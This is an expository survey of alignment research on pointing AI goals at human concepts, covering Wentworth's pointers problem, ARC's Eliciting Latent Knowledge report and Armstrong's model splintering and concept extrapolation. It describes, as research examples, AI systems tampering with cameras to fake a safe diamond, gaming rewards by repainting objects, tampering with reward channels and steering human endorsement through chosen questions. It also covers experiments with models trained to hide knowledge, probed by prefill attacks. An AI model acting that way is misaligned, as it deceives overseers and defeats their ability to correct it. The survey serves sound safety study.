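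Wentworth agreed that there's no obviously correct way to handle the error cases, but he thought a general method for finding correspondences was possible. The two positions are compatible, because a method that finds the trees would leave fewer cases for people to settle by reflection. Demski's approach also has a difficulty, because the AI has to learn what people mean by "endorse", which is another human concept that needs a referent.

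### Objections to the framing

Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Wentworth's post for LessWrong and found the question important but not very new. She considered it close to de Blanc's problem of translating from an agent's old model to its new one. The differences she saw were that Wentworth translates from a user to an AI and uses causal graphs. She thought the post did little to show that causal graphs were an improvement.

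Kosoy's main criticism is that Wentworth gives the person a fixed model, even though people learn. If the person's model is a prior over many possible worlds, their goal has to make sense in all of them. In Kosoy's sketch of a solution, the person has a loose *ontological model*, which gives each event a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one. Each detailed hypothesis the person might come to believe refines this loose model and comes with a map ι from its own states to the loose model's states. The reward for a detailed state s is r(ι(s)), where r is the loose model's reward function.

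This resembles de Blanc's U ∘ φ, but each hypothesis comes with a map, so there is no need to search for one afterwards. The agent can then maximise a reward that depends on latent variables without knowing the correct world model in advance. The drawback is that the loose model can never change. If it has only one state for the right end of the corridor, every refinement gives the loading bay and the cupboard the same reward. If it includes ghosts, every hypothesis the agent can consider must contain something that corresponds to a ghost.

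Kosoy agrees with Demski that the AI should use the person's prior. But if the person already acts almost optimally given that prior, it's unclear how an AI with the same prior could do better. She answers that the AI has different sensors and actions, including access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses.

Another reader doubted that people have a single set of values to point to. He compared human values to the fractions that approximate pi, where 22/7 is easy to remember, 355/113 is more precise, and the better choice depends on the use. Wentworth accepted that a person's values might not rank every pair of outcomes, in which case representing them takes a set of utility functions. But each function in the set still takes latent variables as inputs.

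Another objection is that the post combines two problems. One commenter expected advanced AI to understand very well what people mean by English words, which would solve the problem of finding the right variables but leave the problem of motivation. If a person and an alien talk until they agree on what human happiness is, and the alien still doesn't care about it, their problem is quite different from that of a child who believes in ghosts.

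Language models have made this objection stronger. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a LessWrong post, imagines an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. A helpful person today can work out the purpose of the question and give an answer that serves it, even without believing in souls. A commenter on the post argues that a language model can do the same, since it learned its world model largely by predicting what people would write, and so represents what people believe about souls just as it represents what they believe about vampires. Another commenter thought the modern replacement, moral status, was about as confused a concept as the soul.

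Wentworth answers that an AI can have the right concept even if its designers have no way to point to it. Suppose designers train an AI to maximise how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power plant. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still provide a design with harmful side effects that nobody will notice until after the button is pressed. Wentworth thinks pointing can fail because a referent is missing or because the training signal doesn't pick out an existing concept. He treats motivation as a separate problem, and asks only for a specification that would lead an AI to do what the person meant if the AI followed it.

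The commenter was right that these failures need different remedies. Better interpretability tools, for example, might find the AI's concept of happiness, but they cannot find a ghost, because ghosts don't exist. Still, the objection does not show that the failure of training signals is minor. "Understanding" can mean that the AI's concept covers the same things as the person's, or only that the AI can predict how the person will use the word. Demski argues that training on outputs cannot distinguish an AI that has taken on the intended concept from one that models the people giving feedback.

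### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) isolate this failure in an example where the referent plainly exists. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with machinery that only an AI can operate. A *predictor* uses the camera footage so far and a proposed plan to predict what the camera will show. The AI searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

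The predictor presumably has to represent the tampering in some form to predict the footage correctly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a *reporter*, a second output attached to the predictor, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from what the predictor represents rather than what the camera shows.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a network of variables much like Wentworth's. The human has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor may have a variable for what is at each point in space. A *direct translator* finds the diamond among those points and converts its position into the human's terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe. It substitutes the person's estimate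 for the thing they care about, which is the same mistake as in the genocide case.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases where people are sure what happened. In those cases the translator and the simulator give identical answers, so training does not favour the translator. If the labellers make a mistake, training favours the simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake.

The report proceeds as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a case that defeats it. The builder first tries to get better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results, but a simulator that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would still match those labels. AI assistants could extend human science, but ordinary training may discover things about the world more efficiently than any science that people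 can follow. The builder then proposes to search for the change to the human's own model that most improves its predictions. In the worst case, the best model has no variable for diamonds, so the people who adopt it have an ontological crisis themselves and can label only the footage.

Since better data is not enough, the builder tries to penalise the simulator for how it works. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator seems to need only a dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might help. But the dictionary grows with the predictor while the human model stays the same size, so with a large enough predictor the penalty could favour the simulator. Another idea is to favour reporters that can answer before the predictor has computed the final footage. The breaker responds by describing a robber who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only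 if nobody will ever know. A reporter can answer early by stopping as soon as it has shown that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, and in this case its answer would be wrong. The breaker's case against penalising computation time was weaker, and the report leaves that idea open for further research.

These counterexamples show only what could happen, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case where it fails. They set this standard because they want a method that keeps working however capable AI becomes. They also consider only straightforward questions with unambiguous answers, which excludes questions about ghosts, depression and the parcel robot's right end. A solution to ELK would therefore leave much of the pointers problem unsolved.

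The report expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposals in early 2022, received 197 of them and paid out $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* gave an honourable mention to a strategy of rewarding reporters whose answers differ between two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A simulator has to give the same answers in both. However, a reporter could also earn the reward by basing its answers on an irrelevant detail that differs between the worlds.

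The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a follow-up approach that looks for cases where the predictor forecasts a visible diamond for an unusual reason. This replaces translation with something closer to Wentworth's explicit error. It doesn't require finding the predictor's concept of a diamond, but it could raise false alarms whenever the vault protects the diamond in a new way.

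Later experiments with language models have mostly tested an easier task. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, but they could recover it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the fact that the user was female, while denying that they had it. The most effective techniques were based on *prefill attacks*, in which the experimenter writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

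These results are encouraging for finding out what a model conceals, but the secrets were ordinary human concepts that the experimenters had chosen, so nobody had to translate the model's concepts into human ones. *MechELK* (2026) describes a method that locates knowledge in a model's internal activity, tests whether that knowledge plays a causal role, and brings it out without retraining the model. The method identified the knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's visible answer was wrong or evasive. Researchers need to know the right answers to score such a test, so a simulator of a well-informed person could pass it too.

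*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) returns to the distinction between the translator and the simulator. During training, developers tell a language model how good its evaluator is, from weak to strong. After training, users ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This might work if the model learns that better evaluators are better because they are closer to the truth. But the training data includes no ideal evaluator, and a model could fit the same data by learning to satisfy an extremely careful human. That human would still miss any tampering that depends on physics no human understands.

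## Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Christiano and colleagues, with their worst-case standard, and Demski, with his appeal to reflection, both judge proposals against an ideal. Since 2020, Stuart Armstrong has argued for the more modest aim of studying the change from one imperfect model to the next, instead of treating each model as a rough copy of a perfect one.

He uses AIXI as an example of what the ideal leaves out. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world. As it learns quantum mechanics, it shifts probability from programs that simulate classical physics to programs that simulate quantum physics. But it makes such shifts after every observation, including routine ones, and nothing in the algorithm marks this one as unusual. A designer who wants the agent to stop and check its goal at that moment therefore has no signal to trigger the check.

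Armstrong finds it misleading to describe such a change afterwards as ordinary Bayesian updating, in which the agent reweights hypotheses it already had, though it is always possible to do so. The agent lacked a feature, and the hard part was deciding what to do about its goal once it gained that feature. A description in which the agent's hypotheses already include the feature leaves out this decision.

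Ethics gives him another reason. Some philosophers hope to discover the true moral system and others hope to construct one, but neither group has a system that a programmer could implement, so there is nothing to approximate. People do have partial rules of thumb and some sense of what counts as improving them. An ideal theory could also be harder to develop than necessary, because it would have to cover cases that people could simply avoid creating, such as a slave race engineered to want slavery. It could still be too narrow if physics turned out to allow something, such as time travel, that nobody had included in the list of possible universes.

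Armstrong says the aim therefore changes from matching people's actual but idealised values to constructing "reasonable extensions" of the values they have. This removes the need to find a true set of values, but someone then has to define what makes an extension reasonable.

### Refinements and refactorings

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of *features*, the properties and quantities that the model can represent. E is the set of *environments*, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to be valid. Q is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. This definition doesn't require the hidden states and time steps that de Blanc's method needed, so it covers a gas law as well as a causal graph.

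Suppose a new model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} replaces M. A map q sends new environments back to old ones, the same direction as de Blanc's φ. It must cover every environment in E, but it need only be defined on a subset E₀* of E*. M* is a *refinement* of M if its predictions, translated back through q, are at least as good as M's by some standard such as accuracy or simplicity.

Armstrong illustrates this with gases. The old model's features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. Its Q is the ideal gas law, which makes pressure times volume proportional to amount times temperature. The new model adds the volume that the molecules take up, which differs from gas to gas. This allows the more accurate van der Waals equation, which also corrects for the attraction between molecules. The map q drops the added feature, so it sends a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same pressure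 and temperature, which are different environments in the new model, to the same environment in the old one.

A *refactoring* of an old reward function R is a reward function R* on the new features such that

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every environment e* in E₀*.

A refactoring looks like de Blanc's U ∘ φ, but its values are fixed only on E₀*, where the old model applied. It can take any value elsewhere, so one reward can have many refactorings, and an agent can compare them.

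Suppose a machine fills one-litre bottles at 300 kelvin and earns a point for each bottle that holds one mole of gas. The ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar for one mole, so a goal about amount and a goal about pressure are equivalent. The van der Waals equation gives about 24.6 bar for a mole of nitrogen but about 22.4 bar for a mole of carbon dioxide, so a machine that fills each bottle to 24.9 bar will put in roughly 13% more than a mole of carbon dioxide. Both goals are refactorings of the old one because they agree wherever the ideal gas law held. To choose between them, the machine needs information about whether its owner sells gas by amount or by pressure.

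### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong's main example, which he takes from Yudkowsky, is a factory that handles two kinds of object: *rubes*, which are smooth red cubes that don't glow at night, and *bleggs*, which are furry blue eggs that do. A person who looks only at colour trains an AI to count rubes, but the AI detects all four features. Each feature is 1 if the object has the rube's version and 0 if it has the blegg's.

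Counting red objects gives the right total. So does counting smooth objects, cubes or dark objects, or any weighted sum of the four features whose weights add up to 1. One such sum is

R = cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red.

| Object | Calculation | R | Reward for counting red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 + 0 + 0 − 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Furred red dark cube | 1 + 0 + 0.5 − 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
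| Blue smooth dark cube | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Blegg painted red | 0 + 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 | 1 |

If training includes only ordinary rubes and bleggs, the trainer sees a perfect score. But if the AI gets a paintbrush, it can double its reward by painting the rubes blue. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 kinds of object, and training has determined the reward for only two.

Armstrong points out that the minus sign in front of "red" can be harmless. If the AI can see only that an object is red, it can use Q to infer that the object is probably a smooth dark cube, and expect a reward of 1. This works as long as the old correlations hold. If 30% of red objects are bleggs painted red, the expected reward drops to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and if most are, it becomes negative.

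The refactorings all agree while the factory handles only ordinary rubes and bleggs, so having more than one is not yet a problem. They also agree if some rubes are reddish-purple, provided that colour still goes with shape. They disagree once something like a furred rube appears.

However, the refactorings also disagree when nothing interesting has happened. If one more ordinary rube arrives, "the number of red objects, not counting that one" matches the old reward in every situation the old model covered, so it is also a refactoring. By this standard, any change to the world would break any goal.

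Armstrong therefore considers only *natural refactorings*, which must approximately equal R ∘ q where the old model applied and be simple to define from simple features. *Model splintering* occurs when a refinement allows several natural refactorings that differ substantially. Features, like rewards, can splinter. For example, special relativity splinters the Newtonian feature "total rest mass".

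The unnatural version is occasionally the right one. One reader of Armstrong's work imagined a manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave both alone, so the manager wants it to sort every rube except that one.

The definition also doesn't clearly help the parcel robot, whose old "right end" turned out to be two places, a loading bay and a cupboard. If q sends both places to the old right end, every refactoring has to give both the full reward, so the goal hasn't splintered and the robot keeps using the cupboard. If q covers only the bay, perhaps because all the training deliveries went there, the cupboard lies outside the old model. Then "in the bay" and "anywhere with a right-end reading" are both natural refactorings, and the robot can notice that they disagree about the cupboard. Someone has to decide which new environments the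 old model already covered, and the formalism provides no method for doing so.

### Why splits must be sought from the training model

An exact refactoring of an exact refactoring is also an exact refactoring of the original reward. The same isn't guaranteed for natural refactorings, which matters in practice for an AI that learns gradually.

Suppose an AI that can see only colour learns to count red objects in a shed where every red object is a cube and every blue one is an egg. It then moves to a wider world where colour and shape vary independently. Its reward has one natural refactoring there, which is to count red objects. When the AI later learns to see shape, its reward is already defined by colour throughout the wider world, so there is again only one natural refactoring, and the reward doesn't splinter at either step.

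If an AI went straight from the shed to the wider world with both features, it would have two natural refactorings, because the labels from the shed fit "red" and "cube" equally well. The gradual learner settled on colour only because it could detect no other feature at the time.

Armstrong concludes that an AI should compare each new model with its model of the training environment, rather than with its latest version of the reward. It also has to recheck the old data for features that nobody noticed during training. For example, the AI in the factory might discover that every rube it trained on contained palladium and every blegg contained vanadium. The metal then explains the labels as well as colour did. If the wider world has plenty of rubes that contain vanadium, the reward has splintered. This test is useful because it can detect a problem with a feature that neither the person nor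 the AI knew about. But it depends on what the old records contain, and photographs of rubes would not show the metal.

*Reward splintering for AI design* applies the same check to people. An AI earns a reward whenever someone clicks a button to say they are happy with a conversation. When it later learns to recognise smiles, it finds that they fit its past rewards almost as well as clicks do. Smiles and clicks stop matching when a smiling person leaves without clicking, or a bored one clicks at random. An AI's own actions can also break a correlation. For example, if an AI trained to enforce the law becomes powerful enough to change it, it can prevent lawbreaking more easily by changing the law than by enforcing it.

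### A penalty for untypical worlds

Some features never vary in training, so the labels contain no information about them. An AI that learns to tell happy people from sad ones might replace them all with smiling robots, because every person in its training data, happy or sad, was equally human. To prevent this, Armstrong suggests penalising worlds whose features are unlike those in training. He measures how typical an environment e is by log Q(e), which is 0 for a certainty and becomes more negative as e becomes less probable. If R_τ is the reward learned in training and max R_τ is its highest value there, his new reward is

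(max R_τ − R_τ(e)) · log Q(e).

The formula does not work as it stands, because the bracket is zero when a world earns the highest reward, so the penalty disappears however strange the world is. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. A world full of people who are almost as happy as possible earns 0.9 and has a probability of 0.01, so it scores 0.1 × (−4.6) = −0.46. A world of smiling robots earns 1 and has a probability of one in a million, but it scores higher, at 0. If a world can earn more than the training maximum, as the blue cube does, the bracket becomes negative and the AI can raise its score by making the world less probable.

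Armstrong also suggests adding a multiple of this product to R_τ. This has the same flaw, because the added term is still zero for the robots. Adding a multiple of log Q(e) itself would do what he seems to want. With a multiplier of 0.1, the happy people would score 0.9 − 0.46 = 0.44 and the robots 1 − 1.38 = −0.38.

Armstrong thinks even a working penalty would almost certainly be too restrictive. If time is one of the features, for example, everything that happens after training is untypical. He proposes adding more examples, such as robots labelled as bad, or exempting some features from the penalty. Designers could exempt the date, or tell a medical AI that digestion and brain activity may not always occur together and that it should preserve brain activity.

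Choosing the exemptions requires knowing what people care about. Suppose an AI learns to drive from recordings of trips to the airport in which every passenger survived and every taxi was yellow. Armstrong observes that the AI has no reason to value the passengers' survival over the color of the taxis. An engineer can exempt the color only because they already know that survival is what matters.

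### Generating extensions and choosing among them

Franklin and colleagues say that concept extrapolation, the response to splintering, should preserve as much of a concept's meaning as possible. The AI first generates several extensions of the goal that fit the data it already has, then chooses among them or combines them.

*Value extrapolation partially resolves symbol grounding* describes an AI trained on videos of happy people. Its designers want more happy people, but the data also fits a goal of making more videos. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong accepts that the video goal will always fit best, since videos are what the AI was shown. He argues that the intended goal should still be easy to find, because a decent world model includes the fact that the videos show real people in some recognisable state. That fact explains the data far more simply than a theory about share prices or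 the moons of Jupiter. He says he believes this strongly but hasn't proved it.

If the AI has both goals as candidates, Armstrong considers most of the problem solved. A person can tell it which one they meant. Otherwise, it can maximise a mixture with diminishing returns, such as log(R₁) + log(R₂), where R₁ counts happy people and R₂ counts videos. Suppose it has 100 units of resources, and each unit can produce one happy person or a thousand videos. If the AI maximised R₁ + R₂, it would make only videos. With logarithms, the factor of a thousand only adds a constant to the total, so the AI uses 50 units on each goal. It produces 50 happy people and 50,000 videos, which is wasteful but much better than no people.

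This depends on how the AI counts its candidates. If it had 99 goals about different kinds of video and one about people, an equal split would leave the people with one unit. Armstrong expects the simplest candidates to fall into two rough groups, one about the videos and one about the people in them. Weighting the groups equally would avoid this problem. A commenter worried that as the number of relevant features grows, the space of possible goals grows much faster than the part of it that contains happy people.

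Armstrong's work with images suggested how an AI might decide which candidates are worth considering. In one task, each picture has two handwritten digits, one above the other. Both are zeros or both are ones, and the label is their shared value. People see two features that could explain the label, but any curve in either digit could also explain it, so there are hundreds of candidates. The unlabelled pictures that the AI sees later narrow these down. If they show a zero above a one, the AI should separate the top digit from the bottom one. If they show digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should separate left from right instead. The AI therefore needs only the candidates that its experience has started to separate. But a future change may separate features that have always gone together so far.

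Armstrong regards asking a person to make the choice as a stopgap for current systems. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes how this could fail. Suppose the AI can predict that one question will lead people to endorse one goal and a different question will lead them to endorse another. It could then choose its own goal, and get people to approve it, by choosing which question to ask. Designers could train it on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but a capable enough AI could also influence what people label as manipulative. After that, people have nothing left to teach it, and it has to complete the extrapolation using its own judgement.

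Asking may fail even earlier. One reader who otherwise liked the proposal pointed out that an image classifier can show people the pictures it is unsure about, but an advanced AI's concepts may be too complicated to show to anyone. The AI could use its own intelligence to work out how to ask, but then the check would depend on the motivation it was meant to test.

*Reward splintering as reverse of interpretability* offers a standard for a good choice. When an algorithm has to depart from a person's simple model of what it should do, it should do so with as little complexity, distortion or manipulation as possible. This is sensible, but the least complex extension may not be the least distorting.

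### Can "natural" be made precise?

The definition of splintering depends on what counts as "simple" and what counts as "approximately equal". *Reward splintering for AI design* tries to replace these words with quantities. It gives each candidate reward r a weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d measures how far r is from the labelled rewards and c measures how complicated r is. If m(r) is the most reward the AI could expect by maximising r, the amount of splintering is

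Σ f(r) · m(r) − m(Σ f(r) · r), summed over every candidate r.

This measure compares what the AI could achieve by pursuing each candidate separately with what it could achieve by pursuing them all at once. Suppose that counting red objects and counting cubes each have a weight of 0.5. In a day, a machine can paint ten eggs red, press ten blue cubes or make four ordinary rubes. The best score on either candidate alone is 10, but the best score on the mixture is 5, so the splintering is 10 − 5 = 5. If the machine could make ten rubes a day, the measure would fall to 0, because the same plan would be best for both candidates. The measure improves on the verbal definition because it ignores disagreements that the AI has no reason to act on.

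But c(r) still depends on the language used to describe the rewards. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed the problem with an invented word, "grue", for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Before that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue. "Grue" seems more complicated because its definition mentions a date, but in a language whose basic words are "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", the definition of "green" would need the date instead. Armstrong acknowledges this dependence, noting that it makes a big difference whether a new feature is temperature or the difference from a standard temperature.

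Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked him whether this meant that concepts were splintering all the time. Filan's example was the blockchain, the record of Bitcoin transactions, which keeps getting longer, so the world is always entering a new state. When the next block arrives, any goal could carry on as usual or reverse.

Armstrong agreed that they were. He said the set of possible extensions is huge and always growing, but the set of useful and acceptable ones is not. He suggested combining extensions in a mixture with diminishing returns. Filan replied that this can't work for exact opposites. Suppose he wants his bank balance to be high, and one extension reverses this at the next block. The two extensions then agree on nothing, so no compromise is possible. Armstrong conceded that such mixtures don't really work for directly opposed values, and called the conservative combination "more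 a placeholder than a full method".

Armstrong had other reasons for rejecting the reversal. If Filan really wanted a low balance after a certain block, something in his behaviour should hint at it. People's other values don't reverse for no reason either, and if asked, people would say they don't want them to. Programmers could also add a rule against sudden reversals to the method by hand. Armstrong saw nothing wrong with this, although he recognised that it builds in human value judgements, as a spam filter does when its designers decide that list articles are probably clickbait.

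Armstrong also argued that the odd extensions would tend to cancel out, since for each one that reverses a value there is another that doubles it. Filan objected that a value and its opposite average to zero, which would leave the agent caring about nothing. Filan was partly right, because if the original value counts as 1, a reversed value of −1 and a doubled value of 2 average to 0.5, so the agent would care half as much as before. Armstrong then gave a better pair, an extension that stops valuing human life and one that values it twice as much, which average to 1. But the result depends on which odd extensions the agent includes and how much weight it gives them. As Filan observed, this amounts to a prior over concepts, which Armstrong said he would base on complexity and on what other human values are like.

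Armstrong argues more broadly that this is the same problem as induction about facts, which nobody has completely solved, though people still predict the colour of emeralds. This seems a fair reply to the claim that grue-like goals make extrapolation impossible. However, someone who bets that emeralds are grue will eventually examine one and see the mistake, whereas no observation will show that an AI has extended "happiness" badly. Armstrong (2026) accepts this difference in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, writing that even with unlimited observations and computing power, extending values would involve moral choices that observations alone don't supply.

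### Whether extrapolation is possible

Filan also asked what would have to be true for a concept to have one preferred extension. Armstrong answered that the easy case is when the everyday concept approximates a simple underlying one that already exists, as mostly turned out to be true in physics. Human values, in his view, are contradictory pieces that people acquired in different situations, and they don't approximate anything. He concluded that no theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail.

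His evidence that it can succeed comes from history. The men who declared that "all men are created equal" did not intend to give women the vote, but he sees a fairly straight line from that sentence to the suffragettes. Societies also built a workable principle of legal equality out of people's instincts about fairness, even though those instincts vary with how someone tells the story. He concedes that a society starting again from the same instincts might have built a different principle.

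These examples offer limited reassurance, because the people judging the result hold the values that the process produced. Armstrong himself doubts that people keep their "true values" through such changes, and thinks it more accurate to say that they decide afterwards which values were the true ones. An AI that extended human values in a strange direction could also decide afterwards that the resulting values were the true ones.

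It is harder to describe another of Armstrong's examples as a success, in which Homer programs an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Honour has since splintered into reputation, chastity, vengeance, personal integrity and several other things, although people in honour cultures would have been sure it was one thing. Armstrong asks how we should have advised Homer to extend the concept, and rules out telling him to use our own concept instead, since ours will splinter too. The formalism would at least let Homer's AI identify several candidates, but it would not settle what the AI should do about vengeance, which is as natural a part of honour as integrity is.

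### A scheme that fits every problem

*“Generalised” models*, an undated slide presentation by Armstrong, describes most of AI safety in terms of splintering. An AI that tampers with its reward channel splinters the equation "reward channel = desired behaviour". The presentation treats *Goodhart's law*, by which a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it, as a case of the measure splintering from what people wanted. It also includes the whole problem of building a friendly AI, because "friendly" is well defined only in typical situations.

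A scheme this broad may explain very little, a risk Armstrong acknowledges when he warns that "cure-alls cure nothing". A reader asked how splintering differed from several existing machine-learning ideas, such as *underspecification*, where a training process could equally well return many models that predict differently on new data. Underspecification usually concerns models with the same inputs. Splintering seems to add a comparison between an AI's old model and its new one, which can reveal a rival explanation of the old labels that nobody could have stated at the time.

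The mathematics has a similar weakness. Armstrong wanted a formalism that could describe any change of model and make the change easy to understand. In his slides, he calls the formalism universal but admits that it doesn't integrate features or improvements to Q very well, so changes of model are "not so easy to understand". He told Filan that universality takes little to achieve in mathematics, and that he could easily construct toy examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. For him, the main benefit of universality was the assurance that the framework would cover every change of ontology. That benefit is modest, because being able to describe every change isn't enough to predict which ones will be dangerous.

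Armstrong now calls the project *value generalisation*. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* claims in its theoretical half that most alignment failures are failures of value generalisation, and that researchers can't break alignment into simpler problems without solving value generalisation. In the practical half, Armstrong divides the work into three tasks: recognising when an AI has left its training distribution in a way that matters to its values, working out which features it should then use, and reaching a good decision that it can later criticise and improve.

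He expects this to be harder than generalising about facts, because science can discard a concept that stops being useful. Biologists dropped vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force, and lost nothing by it. An AI told to avoid human suffering can't drop "suffering" on the same grounds, even if its new model predicts everything without it. He also expects progress on values to make AI more capable in general, but thinks progress on capabilities probably won't help with values.

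Armstrong says that whether all these problems belong together is a judgement call, and he considers this the crux of his plan. He proposes to find out by attempting the project and seeing whether it succeeds quickly or "falls apart into disparate disconnected problems". The strongest evidence that they belong together would be a method developed for one problem on his list that also worked on another. If each problem needs its own definition of "natural", giving them all one name will have explained little.

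## Acting cautiously when possible goals disagree

An AI with several candidate goals doesn't always have to choose between them. If some action is good enough under every candidate, the AI can take it without settling what its goal means. If there is no such action, it can ask someone or hold back. Both responses count as *conservative behaviour*.

Suppose the parcel robot has its better floor plan and has detected that "the right end" fits both the loading bay and the cupboard. It has two candidate goals: R₀ counts parcels left in either place, while R₁ counts only parcels in the bay and subtracts points for any that someone has to fetch from the cupboard. The robot can fill the cupboard, which is nearer (action A), use the bay (action B), or do nothing. The table also includes a third candidate, R₂, under which the owner wants the bay kept clear for a lorry.

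| Action | R₀ | R₁ | Worst of R₀ and R₁ | R₂ | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fill the cupboard | 10 | −2 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| B: use the bay | 4 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot averages R₀ and R₁, it gets 4 for the cupboard and 3.5 for the bay, so it fills the cupboard. If it instead chooses the option whose worst score is higher, it uses the bay, which is acceptable under both goals. The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling every score under R₁ doesn't change which option R₁ ranks higher, but it changes the averages to 3 for the cupboard and 5 for the bay, so the robot would use the bay.

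Adding R₂ changes the worst-case choice to doing nothing, even though under each of the three goals, some way of moving the parcels would score higher. Extra candidate goals can lower an action's worst score but never raise it, so a robot that considers enough of them will do nothing.

A longer list may still leave out the right goal. If the parcels contain vaccines that belong in a basement fridge, all three actions let them spoil. No rule for combining the scores can reveal this, because none of the scores depends on the fridge.

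### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers one way to generate candidate goals. It treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence about the reward the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind. If two rewards would have led to the same behaviour in that environment, the fact that the designer wrote down one of them is no reason to prefer it.

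In their model, φ(ξ) lists the features of a path ξ, such as how many steps it spends on grass, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features, w · φ(ξ). The designer wants the weights w\* but writes down the proxy weights w̃. The chance of writing a given proxy is

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(b · w\* · φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average list of features the robot would produce in the training environment by following w̃. The number b measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward:

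P(w\* | w̃) ∝ P(w\*) · exp(b · w\* · φ̃) / Z(w\*).

Z(w\*) adds up the exponential term over every proxy the designer could have written. Computing it exactly would mean planning a path for each of those proxies, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One of their methods uses a sample of proxies. Another treats the proxy as a set of demonstrations of good paths, where b sets the number of demonstrations.

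Suppose the designer expected only grass, dirt and a target. No path in training touches lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and the weight on lava drops out of the exponential. The robot learns a lot about how the designer feels about grass but ends up with the same beliefs about lava that it started with. It then draws a sample of weights from these beliefs and picks the path with the best worst case:

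ξ\* = argmax over ξ of min over w of w · φ(ξ).

If the sampled weights on lava are −5, 0 and 5, the worst case is −5 for each step on lava, so the robot goes around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map added 5% lava. A robot that took the proxy literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. This is a small version of the rubes and bleggs problem, where several features explain the training labels equally well.

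These versions had a ready-made feature for each terrain. In a harder version, each terrain produced a noisy list of 50 numbers, and the designer forgot that lava might exist. The method still helped when the designer defined the reward directly on those numbers. Every method did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. A classifier with no category for lava resembles an old ontology that remains in use after the world model changes. The classifier discards information the robot needs before the robot starts to reason about its reward.

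The robot is just as uncertain about good surprises. If the map contained a pot of gold that was absent in training, the sampled weights on gold would range as widely as those on lava, and the robot would avoid the gold too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

Worst-case planning also needs a baseline. In the parcel example, adding 10 to every score under R₁ leaves the ranking under R₁ unchanged, but the worst score across R₀ and R₁ becomes 8 for the cupboard, 4 for the bay and 0 for doing nothing. The robot now fills the cupboard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed the same problem and compared several baselines. Scoring the starting state as zero, as the table does for doing nothing, makes the robot stay put when it is very uncertain. Scoring the typical features of the training environment as zero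 worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the test maps being much like the training map. An agent whose world model had changed a lot could not count on that similarity. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists several ways to compute the cautious policy, including taking the worst case for each state or each path, or comparing each state with a baseline.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the agent starts with a prior over true rewards and can feasibly approximate how evidence changes it. This allows a very broad set of candidates, but a reward with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the designer says. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who define rewards as weighted sums of features, give the example of a robot that describes terrain by its red, green and blue values. Probably no weighted sum of those values would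 match what the designer wanted.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* doesn't need a list of candidate goals. It starts from a base distribution γ over ordinary actions, such as how likely people are to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and samples an action from it. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it comes close to maximising expected utility.

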